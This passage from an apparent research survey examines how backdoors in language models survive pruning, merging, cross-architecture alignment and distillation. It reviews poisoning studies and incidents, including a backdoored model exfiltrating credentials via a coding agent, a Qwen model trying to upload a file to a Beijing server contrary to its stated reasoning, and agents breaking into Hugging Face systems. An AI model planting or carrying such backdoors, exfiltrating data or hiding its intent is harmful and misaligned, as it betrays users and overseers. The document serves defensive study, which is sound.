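The researchers then removed parts of the poisoned mathematics adapter, in effect pruning it. Without its feed-forward part, the adapter inserted the company's name in 35% of answers instead of 92.5%, and the score for answers about the politician recovered from 32 to 69. Its performance in mathematics did not drop. Removing any one of the four attention parts had less effect, leaving the insertion rate between 75% and 95%. Pruning can therefore weaken a backdoor without visibly harming performance, but only if the user removes the right part. An attacker who expected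 this could presumably train the backdoor into other parts.

A user can also add an adapter to a relative of the model it was made for, such as a chat version of the same base model. A backdoor in the adapter should keep some of its effect in the related model, by the argument from coordinates.

### Merged models

Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one base model into a single model with all their skills. The simplest method subtracts the base model's weights from each version and adds a weighted sum of the differences back to the base:

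θ_merged = θ_base + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃

An attacker who supplies one of the versions controls only one of the differences, and the merge may dilute it. Suppose that, on a triggered input, the correct answer would outscore the attacker's by 4 without the backdoor, and the backdoor adds 6 to the attacker's score. The model then gives the attacker's answer. If the merge gives each version a weight of one third, the backdoor adds only about 2, and the model answers correctly. This calculation ignores interactions between layers, but it shows how dilution can take a success rate straight from 100% to zero.

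Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, observed such a collapse and designed an attack to avoid it. They isolated the part of the weight change that carries the backdoor and strengthened it, then trained the model on a legitimate task so that people would want to use it. The attacker must know the base model but not the other versions, their tasks or the merging method.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The user merges the attacker's model, trained to recognise paraphrases, with two clean models trained on other language tasks. LoBAM, an attack first developed for image models, appears at two strengths. The figures for the merged models cover all three tasks and four merging methods.

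| Attack | Success before merging (%) | Success after merging (%) | Uploaded model's accuracy on its own task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.8 |
| Ordinary poisoned training | 100 | 0 | 77.2 |
| LoBAM, weaker | 100 | 0–0.4 | 6.0 |
| LoBAM, stronger | 100 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Merge Hijacking | 100 | 91.8–100 | 80.8 |

The stronger version of LoBAM also survives merging, but it makes the uploaded model useless for its advertised task, so anyone who tried the model before merging it would reject it. Merge Hijacking avoids this problem. Compared with a clean merge, the merged model's accuracy was within about one point on the two clean tasks and 1.4 to 3.4 points lower on the attacker's task.

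Three of the four merging methods discard part of each weight difference before adding the rest, so they also test a kind of pruning. The attack succeeded 100% of the time under plain addition and between 91.8% and 96.8% of the time under the other three. Yuan and colleagues also report that fine-pruning, a defence that removes little-used neurons and then retrains the model, did not effectively remove the backdoor. Whether a backdoor survives pruning may depend on how the attack was designed, because this one thins out the backdoor's weight change during preparation.

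Merge Hijacking also attacked Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, but the attacker had to build a new malicious model for each base. The copying happens only between models that share a base. For a different base, the method has to be refitted, like those in the previous sections.

### Aligning a weight change to an unrelated model

Models that don't share a base arrange their neurons differently, as in the example with swapped coordinates. A copied edit might still work if someone first translated it from one arrangement to the other. Researchers have tried this with ordinary skills, hoping to avoid fine-tuning every new model.

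Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, feed the same inputs to both models and record the vectors that enter and leave each table of weights. If X_A and X_B hold the recorded input vectors, one per row, they look for the matrix R_in that makes X_A R_in as close as possible to X_B without stretching any direction in A's space. A standard calculation called orthogonal Procrustes alignment gives the answer directly. They obtain R_out from the output vectors in the same way and translate the weight change Δ_A into

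Δ_B = R_outᵀ Δ_A R_in

In the two-neuron example, R_in swaps the coordinates and R_out leaves them unchanged, so the formula turns A's edit into the same edit that refitting produced for B. The two models can have different widths because R_in and R_out can be rectangular.

Son and colleagues use the same formula but compute R_out from gradients instead of output vectors, because every term in the expression for fine-tuning given earlier pairs an input vector with an output gradient. Both teams tested vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, on the same eight classification tasks, such as reading house numbers and recognising traffic signs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, using the largest set of alignment data reported for each test. The last column shows the improvement from the translated change as a share of the improvement from fine-tuning the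 target directly.

| Study | Target model | Unedited | Direct copy | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rinaldi and colleagues | Same design | 60.3 | 60.6 | 75.5 | 92.3 | 47% |
| Rinaldi and colleagues | Wider | 58.8 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 90.4 | 34% |
| Rinaldi and colleagues | Wider and deeper | 73.6 | – | 80.2 | 94.6 | 32% |
| Son and colleagues | Same design | 62.2 | 54.2 | 80.0 | 92.9 | 58% |
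| Son and colleagues | Wider | 57.7 | 53.8 | 76.5 | 92.9 | 54% |
| Son and colleagues | Wider and deeper | 73.0 | 73.0 | 83.2 | 94.7 | 47% |

Where the widths differ, "direct copy" means a copy padded with zeros to fit. In the last row, the unedited figure is the average of the eight accuracies that Son and colleagues list. They give the average as 70.3, which would make the gain look larger.

A direct copy never helped by more than 0.3 points, as the argument from coordinates predicts, and it lowered the score of Son's same-design model by 8 points. Son's team added each change at full strength. Rinaldi's team used validation data to set the strength, so they could weaken a harmful change. A misplaced change to a whole network can evidently do general damage, although the earlier argument suggests that a small edit to one layer would mostly do nothing.

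Alignment transfers some of the skill. When Rinaldi's team applied the same alignment to random weight changes, accuracy rose by less than half a point, so the gains come from what the source model had learned. The evidence from Kawamoto and colleagues is harder to interpret. Their aligned changes reached 71.90%, close to the 72.88% from fine-tuning the target on the same small dataset. But they trained the alignment on 100 labelled images per task, so some of the improvement may come from those labels.

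For language models, the evidence comes mainly from T5, an older family that reads a text with one network and writes its answer with another. Rinaldi and colleagues moved changes from the 3-billion-parameter T5 to the smaller T5-Large, froze the reading network and trained a simple classifier on its output. With the most training data, average accuracy on five language tasks rose from 81.9% to 85.8%, compared with 87.9% for full fine-tuning. In a separate summarisation test, a translated change improved the standard overlap score by 36.5% relative to the unedited target. Most open-weight chat models have a different design, and moving a change within the T5 family is easier than moving one from Llama to Qwen.

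These experiments all move useful skills rather than backdoors, so they don't show what attack success rate a translated backdoor would have. Backdoors may be difficult to translate because the alignment is calculated from inputs that both models have processed, and a rare trigger produces keys very different from those of ordinary inputs. The calculation therefore has little data relevant to the trigger. A translation that only partly preserves the backdoor could also disable it, since the experiments on merging show that a weakened backdoor can fail completely. However, a single association between a trigger and an answer may be easier to transfer than a whole skill.

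An attacker could improve the alignment by including triggered inputs, but that would mean running the target model on chosen examples, which is most of what refitting requires. Translation would be worthwhile mainly for behaviour that took a long and expensive training run to plant.

### The claim that backdoors rarely cross families

*Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reasoning-based backdoor attacks, states that backdoors planted in one model family "rarely carry over to others". These attacks use a trigger to bypass or corrupt the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Some change the model's weights, but others only put misleading examples in the prompt, so the statement is not specifically about copied edits.

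Hu and colleagues cite no study for this sentence. They explain the claim by differences in architecture, training data and safety training, which give each model family its own internal representations. Direct copies between vision models failed, which fits that explanation, but those models differed mainly in training data and size, and the copied changes were not backdoors.

Other measurements suggest that the representations may be less distinct than the survey implies. Son and colleagues compared two vision transformers of the same design, trained on different image collections. The models' internal vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, yet largely the same images had similar vectors within each model. After alignment, the two models' vectors matched much better. If language models from different families are related in the same way, a copied edit or adapter might work, but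 only after alignment.

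## Transfer through distillation and shared poisoned data

Training data can transfer behaviour between unrelated models without the alignment step that a copied weight edit needs. Any language model can train on the same poisoned text, and training produces a separate weight change for each model.

### One example, two weight changes

In the earlier two-neuron example, the trigger has the key (1,0) in model A and (0,1) in model B. Suppose both models train on a single example that asks for the trigger's old output plus (0,1). If training minimises half the squared error, one gradient step of size one changes the table W by

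Δ = e xᵀ

where e is the missing output, (0,1), and x is the key that enters the table. In A, this adds the matrix with rows (0,0) and (1,0). In B, it adds the matrix with rows (0,0) and (0,1). These are the same two edits that refitting produced, although the person who wrote the example needed to know nothing about either model's neurons.

Training on poisoned data in effect refits the attack to the victim model. If the same data works on many models, that shows they can all learn the association, but not that one model's weight change would work in another.

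### How many poisoned documents a model needs

If larger models needed proportionally more poisoned text, an attack that worked on a small model might be impractical on a large one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

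The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when the tokens in a text are less probable. They counted a rise above 50 as noticeable damage, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

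The trigger's rarity may help a backdoor survive fine-tuning and could also explain part of this result. Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the harmless training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

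The figure of 250 applies to one narrow behaviour, producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during the first stage of training, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German gradually weakened during further training on clean text. The 72 models also share a basic design, so they provide more evidence about model size than about model families.

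### Poisoned examples chosen on another model

Poisoned datasets of the same size can differ greatly in effect. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on many small datasets with three planted behaviours: refusing harmless requests, printing a destructive command, and agreeing to harmful requests. The success rate ranged from 3% to 80%, depending only on which examples the datasets contained.

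The selection method, SAILS, trains a small model to predict how well a set will work from its text, then tests the most promising sets by fine-tuning on them. With 1,500 training runs per behaviour, it found sets that succeeded 72% of the time for refusal, 92% for the command and 67% for compliance. Random sets averaged 4%, 39% and 28%.

The team then fine-tuned nine other models on ten SAILS sets and ten random sets for each behaviour, all unchanged. They compared the best set from each group by its loss, which is lower when the model gives the attacker's answer a higher probability after the trigger. The table shows the random set's loss minus the SAILS set's, so a positive number means the SAILS set did better.

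| Target model | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.16 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| Llama-2-13B | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.04 | −0.08 | +0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.03 | +0.76 | −0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.00 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.43 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.03 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.07 |

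SAILS won on six of the nine models for refusal, six for compliance and four for the command. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that what makes a set effective partly carries over between models. The evidence is weak, because a fair coin tossed nine times lands heads at least six times in about a quarter of trials, and eight of the nine refusal margins are 0.04 or smaller. For the command, the Llama models' average advantage comes entirely from Llama-3.2-3B.

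These figures also don't measure how often the backdoor worked. For refusal, the best SAILS set gave a loss of 0.22 on Mistral-7B and 2.01 on Llama-2-7B. If the loss is an average over tokens, as is usual, those values correspond to typical probabilities of about 80% and 13% for each token of the attacker's answer. The set therefore worked much better on Mistral-7B, which comes from another developer, than on Llama-2-7B, an older relative of the model used to choose the set.

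A second test used TRAK, an existing method that estimates from a model's gradients how much each example will help. The team ran TRAK on ten models and tested the set of examples chosen for each model on all ten. A model's own set was not the best one for that model on any of the three behaviours.

Muhamed and colleagues take this to mean that TRAK's scores are specific to each model and don't produce transferable selections. But if that were so, the set chosen using a model's own scores should have had an advantage on that model. A simpler explanation is that the scores are unreliable even on the model that produced them. On Llama-3-8B, the example that TRAK ranked first was never the one that worked best alone. For compliance, its ranking was slightly negatively correlated with the true order, and its top-scoring sets had a success rate of 0%. TRAK also adds up the scores of individual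 examples, which ignores how examples can duplicate or reinforce one another.

If all ten sets had been equally good, a model's own set would have come first in about three of the 30 comparisons. It never did, which is good evidence that a model's own set has no advantage but only weak evidence that it has a disadvantage. This finding is about TRAK and doesn't apply to the sets that SAILS chose.

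Muhamed's experiments also suggest a limit to the finding that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant as clean data grows. When the team doubled the clean data without adding poisoned examples, the success rate of the SAILS attacks fell to 0% under one training procedure, though individual runs under another still reached up to 71%. These datasets contained at most nine poisoned examples, which may be too few for the finding to hold.

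### Distillation from a backdoored teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can learn from text the teacher has generated or from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, if the developer has access to them. The probabilities contain more information than the text because they also show how likely the teacher was to produce other tokens.

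In the ETH Zurich study *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested whether a backdoor survives distillation. They distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2, each of which complied with harmful requests after a trigger, into separate copies of a clean Llama-2-7B chat model. Each student learned its teacher's next-token probabilities on the Alpaca instructions.

The backdoors almost disappeared in the students. The teachers complied with between 10% and 93% of triggered requests, while the students complied with between 0.7% and 5.7%. The trigger raised the students' compliance rates by at most three percentage points. Some teachers had weak backdoors, but even the teacher that complied with 93% of triggered requests produced a student that complied with only 2%.

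De Muri and colleagues attribute the loss to the rarity of the triggers. These seldom or never occurred in Alpaca, so the student was rarely if ever trained on the teacher's responses to them. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) makes the same argument about students that learn from a teacher's written output.

The ETH team tested this explanation by building triggers from several words that are common individually but rarely occur together. A single trigger word slightly raises the probability that the teacher assigns to the planted behaviour, while its visible answer stays normal. A student that copies the teacher's probabilities can learn this association and then misbehave when all the words appear. Transfer grew stronger as more training examples contained at least one of the words, which supports the explanation.

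The table shows results for three pairs of models and two planted behaviours: complying with harmful requests and answering in French. Each cell gives the student's rate of the planted behaviour in per cent, first with the trigger and then without it.

| Teacher → student | Compliance | French answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen2.5-3B | 63.3 / 45.3 | 49.7 / 1.7 |
| Llama-2-7B → Llama-2-7B | 25.3 / 5.1 | 62.8 / 1.9 |
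| Llama-2-7B → Mistral-7B | 20.7 / 21.1 | 68.6 / 3.3 |

The French backdoor passed from Llama 2 to Mistral at least as well as it did within either family. The compliance backdoor did not pass to Mistral. Distillation weakened the student's safety behaviour, but it complied with about a fifth of harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present. De Muri and colleagues describe their method as generalising well across families, but this holds only for the French backdoor. Their evidence for transfer between developers comes from a single pair of models. The attacker must also anticipate what kind of text the developer will use for distillation.

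When the distillation data do contain triggered prompts, the student may learn the backdoor even if the teacher doesn't have it. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) compares distilled students with reference students to separate the teacher's contribution from that of the poisoned data. In Llama and Gemma models, the reference students learned the backdoor almost as well as the distilled ones, so the teacher added little. In Qwen models, where the student was smallest, the teacher was essential, mostly because of the text it wrote. The attack's success rate on a student is not enough to tell whether the backdoor came from the teacher or from the poisoned data.

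### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A teacher model can also pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. In their original experiment, as described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers often came to prefer owls too.

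The effect depended mainly on whether the two models came from the same base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. A short calculation suggests why a shared starting point matters. Let Δ be the small weight change that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the outputs on the number prompts respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the original weights and takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

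Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher's weight change. A student with other starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. Subliminal learning from numbers is in this respect closer to a copied edit than to ordinary poisoning, because it relies on the two models sharing coordinates.

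Dubiński and colleagues showed that a backdoor can transfer through distillation. They trained Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then trained students from the same base model on about 90,000 number sequences that contained no names or French. When the prompt contained a female name, the students answered in French 23.5% of the time, with individual students ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The students never answered in French when the prompt contained a male name or no name.

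These students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities. A student that was trained on only the numbers themselves, from a different teacher, needed 50 times as much data and ended at 8.5%.

The team did not test whether the backdoor could pass to another model family, but they did test whether a skill could. A Qwen teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions, and training on these answers raised a Qwen student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano scored 9.5% after training on the same kind of data, compared with 9.3% for a control. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained directly on counting, so it could learn the skill but did not learn it from the Qwen teacher's answers.

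Later evidence shows that some transfer between model families is possible. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers. The Llama student did so in a few per cent of answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

Transfer also depends on how the student is trained. Feng's team trained a Qwen student on about 26,000 number sequences, and it named the cat only 3% of the time after full fine-tuning but 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA adapter. When they repeated the French backdoor experiment, full fine-tuning transferred nothing and adapters of moderate size worked best. A failure to transfer under one training method therefore doesn't rule out transfer under another, even between models with the same base.

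### Preferences that cross families in ordinary text

Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary answers than through number sequences, which can carry much less meaning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to favour a person, country or religion while giving brief answers to general instructions. They removed every answer that a word filter or a language-model judge flagged for signs of the preference, then trained other models on the rest.

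With Google's Gemma-3-12B as the teacher, a preference for Ronald Reagan reached 96% in Qwen3-14B, 74% in Llama-3.1-8B and 6% in Gemma-4-12B. For Catholicism, the figures for the same three students were 12%, 40% and 38%. Control students trained on clean answers scored zero. The lowest of the six results came from Gemma-4-12B, a newer model in the teacher's family, so belonging to the same family did not predict transfer in these tests.

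*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) points out that a shared starting point can't explain these results. Feng and colleagues traced the effect in the Catholicism data to suggestive words such as "grace" or "reverence", which appeared in about one answer in 200. When they generated similar data and filtered it with a different judge, students picked up the preference about half as often, although this comparison used only one run per setting. Draganov's team found that the preference survived when another model paraphrased every answer. This fits Feng's explanation, because paraphrasing should disrupt patterns peculiar to the teacher but preserve meaning.

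The attack needs far more poisoned text than the gibberish backdoor did. Draganov and colleagues found that success depended on the proportion of poisoned answers, not their number, so 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. This may differ from Souly's result because the preference has no trigger. Every clean answer on a related subject can therefore weaken it, whereas clean text rarely affects a backdoor with a rare trigger. Draganov's team also planted preferences that appear only after a password, but measured the effect of proportion on the version without one.

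### Students of an edited model

An attacker who edits one model's weights might hope to affect other models that developers train on its output. The ETH results suggest that a BadEdit-style backdoor with a rare trigger would usually be lost in distillation unless the prompts happened to contain the trigger. But De Muri and colleagues planted their backdoors by training rather than by editing weights, so they did not test this directly.

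The closest evidence comes from Dubiński's team, who made a Qwen3.6-27B teacher cheat at chess by adding a fixed vector to its internal state, without retraining it. Student models built from the same base model, and trained only on number sequences the teacher generated, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Behaviour planted by changing a model's internal state can therefore pass to a student, at least when the teacher and student share a base model.

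Lazarus might spread more easily than BadEdit because its triggers are common in the target model's agent sessions. A developer who collected sessions from an edited model would probably record the planted command many times, and a model from any family could learn it from the text. But a developer who looked for the command in the training data could find it.

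## Demonstrations and incidents outside the laboratory

Researchers have built several altered language models to show how easily somebody could end up running one, and one team put its model on Hugging Face. Criminals have used fake model pages on the same site to spread ordinary malware. But there seems to be no confirmed public case in which an attacker planted behaviour in a language model's weights and victims then used the model.

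### PoisonGPT

In July 2023, the company Mithril Security uploaded an altered copy of GPT-J, a model that several editing studies have used. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe using ROME to change a single fact, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They published it under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that developed GPT-J.

The edit had no trigger, so anyone who asked about the first moon landing could get the false answer. PoisonGPT is therefore more like the false facts that Chen's team later planted than like a backdoor. The editing method, ROME, was already public, so the new part was distributing the edited model.

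The evidence that the edit was hard to notice is weak. Huynh and Hardouin compared the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, and found that their accuracy differed by 0.1%. Zeng and colleagues later described this as normal performance on "standard benchmarks", but *PoisonGPT* gives a figure for only one. Changing one fact about the moon would hardly affect such a test. The result does show that a hub that screened uploads with general benchmarks would probably have accepted this model.

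The upload also did not fully test whether users would be deceived. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a notice that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but it did not disclose the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the page after the company publicly admitted that the model was malicious. Only EleutherAI's own administrators could upload files under its real name, so a victim would have had to overlook the missing letter, and Huynh and Hardouin don't report that anyone did.

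PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of threats to AI systems, classes PoisonGPT as an "exercise". This is more accurate than Mada's claim, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, that PoisonGPT proves such attacks have already happened "in the wild".

### Backdoors planted by fine-tuning

Later demonstrations have mostly used fine-tuning instead of editing. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear showed that ten malicious training examples could compromise an open-weight model. Paxton-Fear works at the software-security company Semgrep and lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University. Digital Trends reports that she first trained a model to change its JavaScript coding conventions even when instructed not to. She then trained it to write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone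 else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100.

She also found that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. This would fit Souly and colleagues' remark that larger models can learn from fewer examples. But the Digital Trends article does not name the models, say how many there were, or give success rates, so the difference could reflect the models' families or training as much as their size. The article also mentions no trigger. If the model produced unsafe code in response to every request, it had no backdoor in the sense used here.

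flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that a malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Users who check for the hash of the original release would not be affected. This is a good defence for people who want the original. It doesn't help someone who is looking for a fine-tuned or compressed version made by a stranger, because the original developer has published no hash for that file.

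The security company ProjectDiscovery published a much better documented test in October 2026, in *How abliterated models can get you pwned*. The title refers to "abliterated" models, which somebody has changed so that they no longer refuse requests. Getting such a model is a popular reason for downloading altered weights, but the main test used the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to which the company added a backdoor with a small LoRA adapter.

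The company connected this model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, and showed it sending a project's credentials to a server the researchers controlled. The model produced the planted command in all 50 triggered tests and the correct action in all 50 ordinary ones. By the rule of three, the underlying success rate could be as low as 94% and the false activation rate as high as 6%. The total cost was under $50.

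ProjectDiscovery had first tried a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where 15 poisoned examples among 1,500 gave success rates between 75% and 98% in three training runs. The larger model's training set contained 125 poisoned examples, which the company attributes to a harder task with more tools and longer instructions. The company also says this small absolute number agrees with the finding by Souly's team that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow. The comparison is not evidence for that finding, because 125 is more than eight times 15 and the tasks differed.

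Neither account shows how many kinds of model the attack would work on. Mada, at the security company AISLE, tried to find out by training the same behaviour into five models from four developers. Each model had to repair faulty code and, when the code came from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), also insert a harmless extra line. The trigger was therefore a kind of project rather than a fixed phrase.

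| Model | Developer | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Alibaba | no |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Alibaba | yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | yes |
| North-Mini-Code-1.0 | Cohere | yes |
| Granite-4.1-8B | IBM | no |

The five models inserted the line in all 613 tests on kernel code and in none of the 328 tests on other code. The unaltered models never inserted it. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours.

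Mada's demonstration is the broadest, and it includes mixture-of-experts models, which are difficult to edit directly because of their routing. Fine-tuning may avoid that difficulty because it adjusts the weights according to the output of the whole network, including the router. Mada trained a new adapter for each model, so the result is evidence that the method can be refitted to different models, not that an adapter can be copied from one to another.

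The test that produced the perfect scores may have been easy. Although 463 of the kernel tests used files absent from the training data, there were only four such files. The prompt also gave the file's path, which the models could use in part to recognise kernel code. Mada ran the test alone, and AISLE sells security tools and is developing defences against such models, so an independent repetition would be useful.

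Other demonstrations have also required little effort. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, which needed 30 minutes on one GPU and fewer than 100 examples. Chaos Labs' attack took one day, according to the title of *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*.

### Malicious code in model files

Attackers can infect a computer without altering a model's weights, by putting a malicious program next to the weights and persuading the user to run it. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a page that copied the description of a real OpenAI model almost word for word. Users who followed the page's instructions ran a script that installed a program to steal passwords and other data from Windows computers.

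The page reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. The attackers may have inflated that number to make the page look trustworthy. Investigators found six more pages with similar scripts, some advertised as compressed, merged or "uncensored" versions of well-known models.

Sometimes the user doesn't need to run a separate script. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a file format that can run code as soon as somebody loads the file, according to research by the security company F5, quoted by Help Net Security. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* reports that the software company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or less than 0.04%.

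This count does not include backdoors in weights, because scanners for malicious code look for executable instructions and an edited weight file contains only numbers. A safer file format stops malicious code but does not remove a backdoor from the weights. Malicious code also does not raise the question of transfer between models, because its effect depends on the victim's computer, not on the neural network.

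These attacks are still relevant because they use channels that could also carry altered weights. PromptRiskDB describes a researcher who created fake company accounts on Hugging Face. Employees of the real companies asked to join, which let the researcher replace models they uploaded. The researcher used that access to demonstrate malware but could have substituted a backdoored model.

A break-in at the hub could be worse, because an intruder might be able to change files under a developer's real name. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face, quoted by Simon Willison, traced the attack to malicious code in a dataset.

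### Released models that write less secure code for some users

Models have also come under suspicion in their original form. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 50 programming tasks while varying how the system prompt described the customer. The model's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt gave no such description, and 27.2% of the time when it described the customer as an industrial control system in Tibet.

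That comparison probably overstates the typical effect. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the phrase, and the largest of many differences tends to be partly due to chance. With 250 answers for each version, chance could move a rate of 19% by about five points either way. CrowdStrike does report statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. A language model judged the code, and when a person checked 85 answers, the model had identified vulnerable ones correctly 91% of the time.

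CrowdStrike found much the same pattern, often more strongly, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. This could be a case of behaviour passing between model families through training data outside an experiment. To establish that, someone would have to give the same prompts to the Llama model DeepSeek started from.

Two studies in 2026 looked at more recent models. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on five of these models. The table compares code written for a US government user with code written for a neutral user, and shows how often each model refused tasks on subjects politically sensitive in China.

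| Model | Security flaws for the US government user | Sensitive tasks refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | about 130% more | 54 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | smaller increase | 80 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | smaller increase | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | no increase reported | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | fewer | 2 |

The first four models are Chinese, but Kimi K2.5 had the best overall security score of the five. Refusal rates also didn't correspond to security flaws. DeepSeek V4-Pro rarely refused but wrote less secure code for the US user, while Kimi refused about a third of the sensitive tasks and its code was no less secure for that user. If political training causes both effects, they aren't simply proportional to each other, although five models are too few to conclude much more.

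In October 2026, the AI security company Hirundo reported a smaller gap for Qwen3-Coder. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US*, gives the difference as 19%. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) gives the underlying rates, with vulnerable code in 70% of applications for a US defence contractor and 59% for a Chinese one. A gap of that size could easily be chance with 100 applications in each group, but almost certainly not with 1,000. Booz Allen's figure is much larger partly because it counts individual flaws and uses a neutral customer for comparison.

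The gap disappeared after Hirundo changed the model's parameters. This doesn't show that the gap was planted, because retraining can remove accidental associations as well as planted ones.

Several innocent explanations fit these results. Models often produce insecure code. In tests by the company Veracode, 18 models produced vulnerable code 38% of the time, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*. The wording of a prompt can also greatly affect how secure the code is. Secure Code Warrior, which sells security training, found that adding a curated set of security rules reduced its measure of risk by up to 70%. So a change in code quality after a change in the prompt is not suspicious by itself.

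CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow official Chinese positions also taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association affected the code it writes. Booz Allen also says that its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion.

The size of the effect supports the same conclusion. Mada's backdoors raised the rate of the planted behaviour from 0% to 100%, while the phrase about Tibet added eight percentage points to a rate that was already 19%. But a careful attacker might prefer a weak effect because it is easier to deny, so the size is not conclusive. Deliberate poisoning and careless training could produce the same outputs, so telling them apart would take evidence about the training itself, such as the examples the developer used.

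### The Qwen upload attempt

Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* describes another disputed case, in which the Canadian company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead tried to send a short test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing, although its written reasoning had indicated that it would not. Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the attempt.

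Such attempts made up fewer than one in 100,000 of the actions in Cohere's tests. A service whose agents take 10 million actions a week could still see up to 100 attempts a week. Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, could not determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training.

Outside researchers favour the second explanation. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* explains that Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if these routinely saved files to Alibaba's servers, the model could have learned to do so by default. The researchers also criticised Cohere for investigating the cause by giving the model the start of a network command and letting it fill in the address. That method can show which addresses the model has learned, but not how often it would contact them unprompted.

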